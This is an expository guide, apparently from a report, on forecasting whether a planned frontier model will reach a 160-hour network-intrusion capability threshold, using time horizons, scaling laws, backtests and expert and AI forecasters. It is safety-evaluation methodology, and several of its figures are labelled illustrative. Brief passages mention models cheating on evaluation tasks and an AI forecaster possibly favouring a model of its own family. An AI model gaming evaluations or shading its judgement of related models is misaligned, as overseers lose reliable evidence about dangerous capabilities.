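The forecast starts from a reference model, an existing model whose abilities testers have measured. Developers already make a similar comparison for finished models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that a developer may treat a new model as acceptably safe if the model scores consistently below one the developer has already judged safe enough to release. A forecaster can't test the planned model, so the forecast depends more on the measurement of the old one.

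Long time horizons are hard to measure, so Model A's 40-hour horizon is a reason against choosing it, even though it is the developer's newest model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the usual method. Skilled people are timed doing each task, and the model attempts it six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026, METR added a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The suite contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of them and estimated the rest.

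METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But in METR's account of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

The forecaster therefore starts from an older model by the same developer, Model R. The company trained it with 8.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its engineers got it on 1 September 2026, exactly a year before they are due to get Model B. Testers put its time horizon on network intrusion tasks at 20 hours, under the same conditions as the forecast question. That is still long, but tasks of around 20 hours are easier to find and time than tasks of around 40. The forecaster can use Model A as a check later.

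### Estimating effective compute

Model B will use 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as much as Model R. The developer's trial runs suggest that its new methods need a third of the compute that Model R's methods would need for the same result. The two factors multiply:

effective compute = 6 × 3 = 18 times Model R's

The factor of 6 for compute is fairly certain, because the forecaster has checked the declared compute against the chips and the data. The factor of 3 for algorithms is much less certain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 37. The developer's own trial runs are better evidence than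 an industry average, if the forecaster allows for gains that shrink at full scale.

The forecaster should also write down what the 3 includes. Here it covers ordinary progress in both pretraining and post-training, as Whitfill and colleagues' estimate does. A forecaster who later added a separate increase for better reinforcement learning would count the same improvement twice.

### Predicting the error

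The standard formula for a model's loss after pretraining is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the predicted loss on text the model has not seen.
- E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- N is the number of parameters, and A/N^a is the extra error that comes from having a limited number of them.
- D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^b is the extra error that comes from limited data.
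- A, B, a and b are constants. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and a and b set how fast they shrink. (The constants A and B have nothing to do with Models A and B.)

Researchers train many models of different sizes and choose the values of E and the four constants that fit the results best. The best-known fit, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, has E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Suppose Model R has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 87 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.770. For Model B, with 4 trillion parameters and 210 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.751.

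The loss falls by only about 1% because E makes up most of it. A real forecaster would refit the constants to the developer's trial runs, because the 2022 fit comes from far smaller models that used all their parameters for every token. Better training methods also change the constants, so neither figure includes the threefold gain in efficiency.

A model's loss is related to its ability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models that differed in size and in how their developers had stretched limited training data. When the researchers plotted average scores on simple language tests against loss, all the models fell on a single curve. Many of the models could only guess on harder tests, such as mathematics problems, so the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer. Those results also fell on a single curve when plotted against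 loss.

A low loss doesn't show whether a model has a dangerous skill, because loss is averaged over all kinds of text. If one token in 100,000 of the test text concerned breaking into networks, a model could halve its loss on those tokens and its overall loss would fall by less than a thousandth of one percent. Another model could reach the same overall loss by getting better at predicting recipes.

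### Converting the error into hours

A small fall in error can mean a large gain in the length of task a model can finish. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism. Suppose a task has n steps, the model fails at each with probability ε, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 50% gives

n ≈ 0.69 ÷ ε

With a 1% error rate per step, the model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 0.5%, it has the same chance of finishing a task of about 138 steps. The formula is only a rough guide because real agents can notice and correct mistakes. Nobody has a dependable way to convert a predicted loss into a per-step error rate for a network intrusion.

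Forecasters can avoid that conversion by fitting the time horizon directly to effective compute. For Model B, the assumption is that the time horizon grows fourfold for every tenfold increase in effective compute:

time horizon = 20 × 18^0.602 ≈ 114 hours

The exponent is 0.602 because 10^0.602 = 4.

Fourfold growth is steeper than the best published estimate. Whitfill and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families whose members differ in compute but share the same training methods. They found an exponent of 0.454, which means the time horizon grows 2.8-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. A single slope fitted their 30 data points well, though growth flattened somewhat at the top. The data also covered only two families, and they had inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks. With their exponent, Model B's central estimate would be 74 hours. A forecaster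 who wants to use fourfold growth needs evidence from the developer's own models.

Older data may also be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and a line fitted through the years when models crossed that easy stretch would overstate later growth. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which gives some support to using a constant rate from 20 hours upwards.

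A time horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with companies' measurements of AI on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The 114-hour figure therefore applies to self-contained intrusion tasks with clear success criteria, not to work against a defended hospital network. The forecast can still be scored because the question names the test, but the people who set the threshold have to decide how much a pass would mean.

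### Adjusting for post-training and elicitation

Testers measured Model R with the same full elicitation that the question allows for Model B, so the adjustment factor is 1. If they had used only plain prompting and found 10 hours, the forecaster would have to double it before extrapolating, on the earlier assumption that plain prompting halves the result.

Remeasuring the reference model is worthwhile if there is any doubt about the existing measurement. METR first tries different tools on a small practice set of tasks. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set, and people check suspicious runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, which just about fits into the five weeks available.

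The threefold efficiency gain covers ordinary progress in post-training, so the adjustment for post-training is also 1. It would be higher if the developer planned something unusual. For example, if the plan included a month of practice on network intrusions, and the forecaster thought this would lengthen the time horizon by half, the central estimate would rise from 114 to 171 hours and the chance of crossing the threshold from 31% to 54%. This practice would affect the forecast more than a large change in the number of chips would.

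### Stating the probability

The forecaster treats the uncertainty as a bell curve in the base-10 logarithm of hours, with a standard deviation of 0.30. This is almost exactly one doubling, the same uncertainty as in the earlier examples.

P = 1 − Φ((log₁₀ 160 − log₁₀ 114) ÷ 0.30) = 1 − Φ(0.49) ≈ 31%

The 0.30 also needs a justification. One way to calculate it is to estimate how much the typical error from each source changes the result, square these effects, add them and take the square root. This assumes the errors are independent.

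| Source of error | Typical size (illustrative) | Effect in log₁₀ hours |
|---|---|---|
| Model R's measured time horizon | Factor of 1.4 | 0.15 |
| Efficiency gain | Factor of 1.8 | 0.15 |
| Growth per tenfold compute | 3.2 to 5.0 instead of 4 | 0.12 |
| Post-training, elicitation and choice of test tasks | Factor of 1.5 | 0.18 |
| All sources together | Factor of 2 | 0.30 |

The error in the first row may be too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That corresponds to a typical error of about 0.28. If Model R's measurement were as uncertain, the total error would rise to 0.38 and the probability to 35%. More uncertainty raises the probability here because the central estimate lies below the threshold.

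The same calculation can be reversed to estimate how much compute a model would need to cross the threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers, would have a company use scaling laws to make this forecast. An eightfold increase in the time horizon, from 20 to 160 hours, takes about 32 times Model R's effective compute, and Model B will have 18 times. With the same methods, the developer would need about 8.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, instead of 5 × 10²⁷, for an even chance of crossing the threshold. A company deciding how many chips to buy may find this figure more useful than the 31%.

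### Which assumption moves the result most

| Assumption (illustrative value) | If it were half as large | If it were twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per tenfold compute (4) | 48 hours, 4% | 272 hours, 78% |
| Model R's time horizon (20 hours) | 57 hours, 7% | 228 hours, 70% |
| Efficiency gain (3) | 75 hours, 14% | 173 hours, 54% |
| Standard deviation (0.30) | 114 hours, 16% | 114 hours, 40% |

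The growth rate affects the forecast most, because Model B is more than one tenfold step beyond Model R. Changing only the exponent, to Whitfill and colleagues' value, cuts the probability from 31% to 13%.

Changing the exponent or the efficiency figure alone is a mistake, though, because Whitfill and colleagues calculated their efficiency figure from their exponent. They estimated how much algorithms must have improved to explain past growth in time horizons. With a steeper exponent, they would have attributed less of that growth to better algorithms. Combining a steep exponent with an efficiency figure derived from a shallow one therefore counts some of the progress twice. Together, their exponent and their efficiency figure of 3.5 give Model B a central estimate of 80 hours and a 16% chance of crossing.

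The starting measurement comes next. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. If the task times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as times differ between people, every time horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. Part of this error cancels out if the forecaster times the 160-hour tasks the same way as the tasks used for Model R. For example, if the timing method doubles the length of every task, the starting point and the threshold both double, and the probability doesn't change.

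The forecaster can check the efficiency gain against Model A, which used 1.2 times Model R's compute and has twice its time horizon. At fourfold growth, doubling the time horizon takes about 3.2 times the effective compute, so Model A's methods must already be about 2.6 times as efficient as Model R's. The forecaster's threefold gain would therefore make Model B's methods only 14% more efficient than Model A's, which looks low for a developer with a promising new method. If the real gain over Model A is 1.5-fold, the average for similar methods in the earlier example, Model B's central estimate becomes 135 hours and its chance of crossing the threshold becomes 40%.

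Either the efficiency gain is too low, or Model A's 40 hours is too high. The forecaster keeps 31% because few tasks support the 40-hour figure, and records 40% as an alternative. Another forecaster could reasonably use 40% and record 31% as the alternative.

### Other routes to a forecast

The calculation for Model B combines measurements of a reference model, results from the developer's trial runs and a growth rate. Forecasters who have less data, or who want a second estimate, can use other methods.

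| Route | Data it needs | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Small-model extrapolation | Trial runs that use the planned methods | The developer is scaling up a known design, and small models show some of the skill |
| Scaling laws across public models | Compute and test scores for many companies' models | The developer's records are missing or doubtful |
| Trend over time | Release dates and test scores | A quick check, or the plan is still vague |
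| Judgement by experts or AI forecasters | People or models with a known record, and a precise question | The plan contains something new, or the skill has no test |

Extrapolating from small models is the method most specific to the planned run. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) notes that researchers disagree about which signal to extrapolate and which tests to check it on. One method using a "ladder" of small models has fitted well on tests where the model only has to rank a few possible answers. It would be of little use by itself for 160-hour intrusions, since every small model would score zero. The forecaster could instead extrapolate the error on single steps of an intrusion, or use the small runs only to estimate the efficiency gain, as in the calculation for Model B.

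Anyone can collect the data needed to fit scaling laws across public models, but post-training varies widely between companies. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies that found large differences among models with similar training compute. An average across all models would understate what a leading developer can achieve, so the forecaster should look at the best models in each range of compute. The newest models are often missing from the data because their developers no longer publish how much compute they used.

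Extrapolating a trend over time requires the least data but relies on the most unstated assumptions. Model B arrives a year after Model R. At UK AISI's doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks, Model R's 20 hours would grow to 57 hours by then, with a 7% chance of crossing the threshold if the uncertainty is the same. The seven-month doubling time that Whitfill and colleagues cite for 2019 to 2025 gives 66 hours and a 10% chance. The four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports gives 160 hours and a 50% chance.

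Which of these to use depends on whether the pace will last. Better measurement of the past would not settle that, since ErnestScribbler found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A trend line also doesn't depend on Model B's plan, so the forecast would be the same if the developer halved the number of chips.

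For a planned frontier run, a forecaster with access to the records should rely mainly on the developer's trial runs and a well-tested reference model, and use the trend to spot results that need explaining. The weight given to each method should also depend on how well it has predicted earlier models.

### Experts and AI forecasters

Experts can account for things that no formula covers, such as a new kind of training, but they can also be badly wrong about the pace of progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that METR would have measured on software tasks by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, and the 80th percentile was about 40 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6's time horizon was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. The median had been close to an extrapolation of the existing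 trend, so consulting an expert in this case did little to guard against a change of pace.

Experts are probably more useful for estimating the inputs than the final answer. An engineer who has planned large training runs can say whether a threefold efficiency gain is likely to hold at full scale, but may have no better idea than anyone else whether Model B will pass a particular test. Each expert should write down a number and their reasons before any discussion. The forecaster can then use the median as the estimate and the spread as evidence of how uncertain it is.

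*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a public body run several AI forecasters with read-only access to every frontier company's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters' probabilities would determine when regulation takes effect. The main advantage is speed, since a program can update its forecast whenever the records change.

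Abaluck found that the best language models were about as accurate as the median member of the public on general forecasting questions, but less accurate than superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Nobody has yet shown that inside information would make the models as accurate as superforecasters. Abaluck therefore wants the AI forecasters tested first on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark scores, with superforecasters working alongside them until they prove accurate.

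*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 language models could forecast real training runs from technical records. The models were given the settings, the code and the first 20% of each of 682 runs, and had to predict the rest. A score of 0 meant doing no better than repeating the last value, and 1 meant a perfect prediction. On the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. On the noisy rewards of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

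These forecasters were given part of each run, so the results don't show that an AI could forecast Model B in February. By about 24 March, when a fifth of pretraining is complete, a similar system could help update the forecast. Giving the language models the records of related runs cut their error on loss curves by 39%. This finding also applies before the run, so an AI forecaster for Model B should be given the files on Models R and A.

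An AI forecaster could have a stake in the answer if it belongs to the same family as the model it is judging. Abaluck suggests using models from several developers and not telling the companies which ones. The models would run in a secure environment and release only their probabilities, with their explanations sealed for the regulator.

### Skills with no benchmark history

Some of the most worrying abilities have no past scores to extrapolate. For example, nobody may have tested whether earlier models could guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The quickest remedy is often to test those older models now. If the forecaster builds a test in January and runs it on four older models with known compute, it has a short trend by February, which is rough but better than none.

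If older models all score zero, the forecaster can break the skill into parts. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment. Experts name the missing abilities that currently stop people from causing the harm, and testers measure each one separately. Suppose there are three bottlenecks, and the forecaster gives Model B a 60% chance of removing the first, 50% the second and 40% the third. If these outcomes are independent, the chance of removing all three is 12%. If they are as closely correlated as possible, it is 40%. General ability probably drives all three, so the true figure is likely well above 12%. The experts may also have chosen the wrong bottlenecks, or a criminal may get past one of them with a different model.

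A threat simulation tests a large part of the harmful process from beginning to end. In a biological example, beginners attempt safe versions of the main steps, some with a model's help and some without. Simulations cost too much to repeat for every model, but one with Model A would show how its benchmark scores relate to the help it gives in practice. The forecaster would then have some basis for interpreting the scores predicted for Model B.

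METR's draft policy offers a more cautious method, based on tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability could almost certainly do. If a model fails such a task even after a serious effort to make it succeed, it very likely lacks the ability. The forecaster can estimate the chance that Model B will pass this easier test, which is close to an upper limit on the chance that it will have the ability.

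Work that depends on judgement is even harder to track. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two verbal grades show the direction of progress but aren't enough to calculate a growth rate. For such skills, the forecaster should ask experts for a probability, give a wide range and state plainly that the estimate was not calculated.

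### Recording the forecast

Someone outside the team should be able to reproduce the 31% from the record. Abaluck argues that a forecast needs to be as precise as a prediction market contract. It has to specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the place and the model's causal role. The last two matter for a forecast of actual harm, such as a biological attack. For a test result, the forecaster needs to record the elicitation and the calculation instead.

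| Item | Entry for Model B (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Condition | The developer carries out the plan it filed in January 2027 |
| Outcome | Model B completes at least 20 of the 40 secret intrusion tasks |
| Elicitation | Fine-tuning, agent software, standard hacking tools, up to 20 attempts per task |
| Deadline | 1 September 2027 |
| Reference model | Model R: 8.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 20 hours, with the test logs |
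| Inputs | Compute 6, efficiency 3, growth 4, standard deviation 0.30, with a source and a reason for each |
| Adjustments | Post-training 1, elicitation 1 |
| Result | 114 hours, 31% |
| Alternatives | 16% with Whitfill and colleagues' figures, 40% from Model A, 7 to 50% from trends |
| Missing evidence | Records that the developer refused or did not have |
| Files | The data as they stood that day, and the version of the code |
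| Signatures | The forecasters' names and the date |

Judgement is the hardest part of the forecast to repeat. The record should contain each expert's original number, any later change and the reason for it. An AI forecaster may give different answers to the same question, so the team should save the exact model version, the full prompt and every answer, including unused ones.

When new information arrives, the forecaster should add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged. If the developer adopts a better reinforcement learning method in May, the efficiency gain might rise from 3 to 3.5 and the probability to 36%. The record would then show 31% for the January plan and 36% for the May plan. The September test would score the 36%, because the January forecast assumed a plan that the developer has since changed. The 31% would remain as evidence of what the forecaster believed before training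 began.

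## Testing the method on models already trained

The 31% for Model B depends on a growth rate and a margin of error that the forecaster had to assume. A backtest shows how well such assumptions would have worked in the past. The forecaster applies the method to a model that already exists, using only information from before it was trained, and compares the forecast with the model's test results.

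### Running a fair backtest

To backtest the method on Model A, the forecaster works from a frozen copy of the information available on the day before Model A's pretraining began, which is the information date. The copy should contain the plan as it stood that day, not a later record of what the developer did. A colleague holds back the results of Model A and any other model tested after the information date. If Model R's 20-hour result arrived after Model A's training had started, the backtest has to begin from an older reference model.

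The forecaster carries out the whole method, including the choice of formula, and records a probability and a range before the colleague reveals the result. For the next model, the forecaster moves the information date forward, adds the new results to the data and repeats the procedure. Each model must be tested under the conditions the question specifies, so a regulator should require developers to keep the weights of retired models.

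The definition of success must also stay fixed. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), researchers tried to predict when small language models would learn to continue a repeated pattern. They first counted the skill as present once a model reached half of its best score, but one odd result late in training distorted that measure. They then switched to fixed pass marks and registered three predictions in advance, all of which came true in two model families they had not studied before.

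### Scoring probabilities and ranges

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, as *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes. Here is an invented record for four earlier models:

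| Model | Forecast | Crossed the threshold? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Second | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Third | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| Fourth | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.125 |

Whether 0.125 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists published averages of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public, but those come from questions about world events. The fair comparison is with another method's score on the same four models.

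A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If the forecaster believes 31% and says so, the expected score is 0.21. Reporting the developer's 8% instead would worsen it to 0.27. A company that saves money by forecasting low may still accept the worse score.

Calibration is a separate question of whether events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that about three in ten of the 30% forecasts come true. Checking this takes many forecasts. With only ten forecasts of 30%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily see anything from one to five come true.

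Ranges provide evidence sooner because the size of every miss counts. If four backtests missed the measured time horizon by factors of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, the typical miss (the root mean square) would be 0.42 in base-10 logarithms, well above the 0.30 assumed for Model B. Using 0.42 would raise Model B's probability from 31% to 36%. Part of each miss may come from error in the measurement. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate of the length for 29% of its tasks because it had no valid timings from people.

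### How a backtest can flatter a method

A backtest makes a method look more accurate than it is if the answer leaks into the forecast. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) describe two such leaks in AI forecasters. The system may find a report written after the event, or it may have learned the outcome during training. They ask the system old questions from prediction markets and let it read only Reddit posts from before a date early enough to avoid both leaks.

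Leaked answers can have a large effect on backtest scores. *FinForesight* (2026) compared backtests of financial forecasts with live forecasts over matching one-week periods. On one type of task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with unrestricted search scored 0.23 higher in the backtest than live. Restricting the search by date cut the gap only to 0.19. Adding a filter for leaked answers cut it to 0.008.

Human forecasters have the same problem. Forecasts in a 2025 survey were generally more bullish if they were submitted after OpenAI announced its o3 model, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. An information date that is wrong by a few weeks can therefore change the result. Hindsight also affects the choice of formula, since a forecaster who remembers reasoning models arriving will tend to choose one that allows for them. The best protection is to freeze the code now and score its forecasts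 of models that don't exist yet.

Choosing the tests after seeing the results is just as misleading. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. A company that reported backtests on only those 18 would appear to have an excellent method. The forecaster should publish the list of tests before running any of them and report every result.

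### Loss is easier to predict than ability

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used much smaller training runs to predict GPT-4's final loss and its score on a set of coding problems. A year later, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) showed that outsiders could fit scaling laws to about 100 public models without training any. The paper predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. The method needs test scores from the new model's family, so it can't be used on its own before a developer trains the family's first model.

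Predictions of loss have since become very accurate. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the loss of language models with up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. Using physics models, *Predict before you train* (2026) extrapolated up to 113 times beyond the compute in its data, with an average error of 0.26%. But in the earlier calculation, Model B's loss was only about 1% lower than Model R's, so an error of 0.26% would be about a quarter of the improvement.

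Test scores are much less regular. On the other 28 tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or no trend. Details that seem harmless also mattered. On one test of common sense, scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. The models were small by current standards, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may solve some of these problems.

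One such technique, for hard tests on which small models score close to zero, appeared in November in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made the test easier by degrees, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution. They then fitted one formula relating the score to model size and amount of help, and used it to predict the score when the model gets no help.

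The researchers fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP and used it to predict how a 10²³ FLOP model would score on school mathematics problems. The model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that. A standard scaling law was off by 13 points, and by 12 when fitted to models trained with up to 10²² FLOP. Across several model families and three tests, using hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

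This is the strongest result so far for forecasting a skill that small models lack, across a thousandfold increase in compute. The method could suit Model B, because the people who write intrusion tasks could also write solutions to them. But the researchers tested it only on questions with short answers. They expect it to extend to long tasks for agents but haven't tested that.

### Forecasts of agents, and what happened

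In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues backtested six forecasting methods on 38 public models. They ordered the models by release date, fitted each method to the earlier ones and predicted the next group's scores on six benchmarks. For the best models in each group, the typical error ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. The two most accurate methods started from release date rather than training compute. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

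A February 2025 paper forecast how well AI agents would perform in January 2026. With strong elicitation, the forecast was 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 66% on Cybench, a test of hacking. With a plain set-up, it was 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench.

The software forecast was somewhat too high. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* describes progress on SWE-bench Verified as "surprisingly slow", and respondents to a separate survey also overestimated it, predicting a score of 88% by the end of 2025. This does not show whether the forecast for hacking, the skill that matters for Model B, was more accurate.

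*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimated a ceiling that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should stay below, then checked it on models from the next three months. On four of six tests, the share below the ceiling was within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics, newer models repeatedly scored above the ceiling. The check included only amounts of compute within the range of the earlier data, but a forecast for Model B has to go beyond that range.

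### Extrapolating reinforcement learning

Model B's post-training needs its own evidence. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to study how scores rise during reinforcement learning. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^k)

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and the results up to 100,000 hours followed it closely. When they repeated a run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

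Engineering details moved the ceiling much further. With one training method, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. An outsider who did not know about that change would have mispredicted the ceiling by more than four times the normal variation. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier.

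In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. One formula levels off, while the other keeps rising with the logarithm of compute. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, but afterwards one run kept rising and the other levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics, the main subject of the training, and much less so for coding and planning.

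A close fit to past data therefore does not show which formula will hold later. In both studies, the reinforcement learning tests used at most about three times the compute in the fitted data, and most used only twice as much. If Model B gets ten times as much reinforcement learning as Model A, a forecast for Model B will go well beyond the range these studies tested.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

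The largest scored comparison comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts in particular fields. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that language models later achieved.

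| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.50 and the superforecasters' is 0.77. Answering 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25. One mistake about the pace of language models would explain all three failures, so they are not really independent.

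The researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran similar contests between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most and kept doing so in the second year, while machine learning researchers became better calibrated. This supports giving AI experts more weight on questions about AI tests, even if they are no better at forecasting in general.

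Raising every forecast to correct for this record would be a mistake, because some forecasts have been too high. AI 2027, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

### What inside information is worth

Some of these experiments used data that only a developer would have for a new frontier model. Others used public models, so anyone can repeat them. Applying the method to Model B would still require the developer's trial runs.

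| Study | Furthest extrapolation | Error | Who could apply it to Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Predict before you train* | 113 times the compute | 0.26% of loss | Someone with trial runs |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | 1,000 times the compute | 3 points | Someone with trial runs and worked solutions |
| Khatri and colleagues | 2 times the compute in the largest run | Close match on similar problems | Someone with the reinforcement learning logs |
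| Pimpale and colleagues | The next group of models | 8 points for the best method | Anyone |
| *Prescriptive Scaling* | The next three months, with no increase in compute | Within 2 points of the intended share on four of six tests | Anyone who knows the compute |

The errors in the table measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show how much the inside data helped. Three other results come closer to showing this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss corresponds to ability even when developers change a model's size or architecture, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. An outsider usually can't tell whether the data has changed.

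*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted scores on 66 tasks from earlier scores in the same training run and from the loss on individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard scaling law. The extra data accounts for only part of that improvement, because the method was also more flexible.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. It estimated models' capabilities from how they solved easy problems. When the researchers hid the models' written reasoning, which many companies keep private, the typical error in these estimates nearly doubled in coding, hacking and science.

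These results allow a rough estimate of the error in the Model B forecast if the forecaster lacked the developer's records. The forecaster would have to use the published range for algorithmic efficiency, which raises that part of the error from 0.15 to about 0.20. If the error from post-training, elicitation and choice of tasks doubles from 0.18 to 0.36, the total rises from 0.30 to about 0.45. With the central estimate still at 114 hours, the range with a two-in-three chance of containing the true value widens from 57–228 hours to about 40–325 hours.

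The missing information is more valuable than the small change in the probability of crossing the threshold, from 31% to 37%, suggests. Over many training runs that look alike from outside, an outsider would keep answering 37%, while an insider could give some runs 5% and others 75%. If both are well calibrated, the outsider's Brier score would average about 0.23 and the insider's about 0.15. The access described in earlier sections would therefore remove about a third of the error.

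### How forecasts fail

Scores can change suddenly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, jumped from 2% to 25% within months of the test's release. Some of the unpredictability comes from chance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting values and found that the same skill appeared at different points, and that in some of the smallest models it never appeared.

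Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Repeating a small trial run with different starting values would at least show how much chance matters for a given skill. Early signs may help once training has begun. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a precursor to one skill was present inside a model after 8 billion tokens, and the skill was present after 12 billion.

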